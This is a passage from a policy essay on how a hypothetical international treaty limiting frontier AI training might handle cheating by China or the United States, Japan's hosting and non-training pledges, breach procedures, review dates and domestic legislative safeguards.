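North Korea, however, was poor and isolated, and the NPT could survive without it. An AI treaty could hardly survive cheating by China or the United States, because it would depend on both of them stopping. If China cheated and the United States resumed training in response, American companies would quickly need electricity and secure buildings. Washington would probably ask Japan for both, so the hosting clause would probably be the first to be broken. Japanese landlords and utilities would profit, and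 officials could describe a training run as "testing" or "adjustment" of a finished model. Japan's promise not to train its own models might last longer, since a Japanese model would be far behind anyway. If the United States cheated instead, Japan would probably complain in private and keep using American models.

Putting the pledge in a treaty would help it last if the treaty gave Japan a way to respond to a breach without withdrawing. Under the general law of treaties, a state specially affected by a serious breach can suspend its obligations towards the offender alone. That works for tariffs, but if Japan trained a frontier model in response to a Chinese breach, it would be breaking its obligations to every other party too. An AI treaty would need its own procedure, perhaps an inspection, a deadline for stopping the forbidden training run, and then a limited suspension that the other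 parties approved.

It is hard to decide how long the procedure should take. Six months, the notice period in the landmine treaty, could use up the entire lead that Scher and colleagues estimate the United States has over China. A faster procedure would leave inspectors little chance to distinguish cheating from an honest dispute over how many operations a company had used.

Review dates could relieve some of this pressure. A party that thinks the limits are outdated may stay if it knows it can argue for new ones next year. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But every review also gives opponents a chance to attack the limits. Rewriting Japan's security documents gave Takaichi's government an occasion to consider a nuclear exception, and an AI pledge that came up for renewal every few years would face the same risk each time.

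Japan could reduce that risk by setting the training limit separately from the pledge. A technical body would adjust the limit each year within a range set by the Diet, and the pledge would continue until the Diet voted to end it. But the technical body could then weaken the pledge without a public vote by raising the limit a little at a time. The Diet could require a two-thirds majority for larger changes, but an ordinary majority could later repeal that requirement, because a Japanese statute cannot bind a later Diet.
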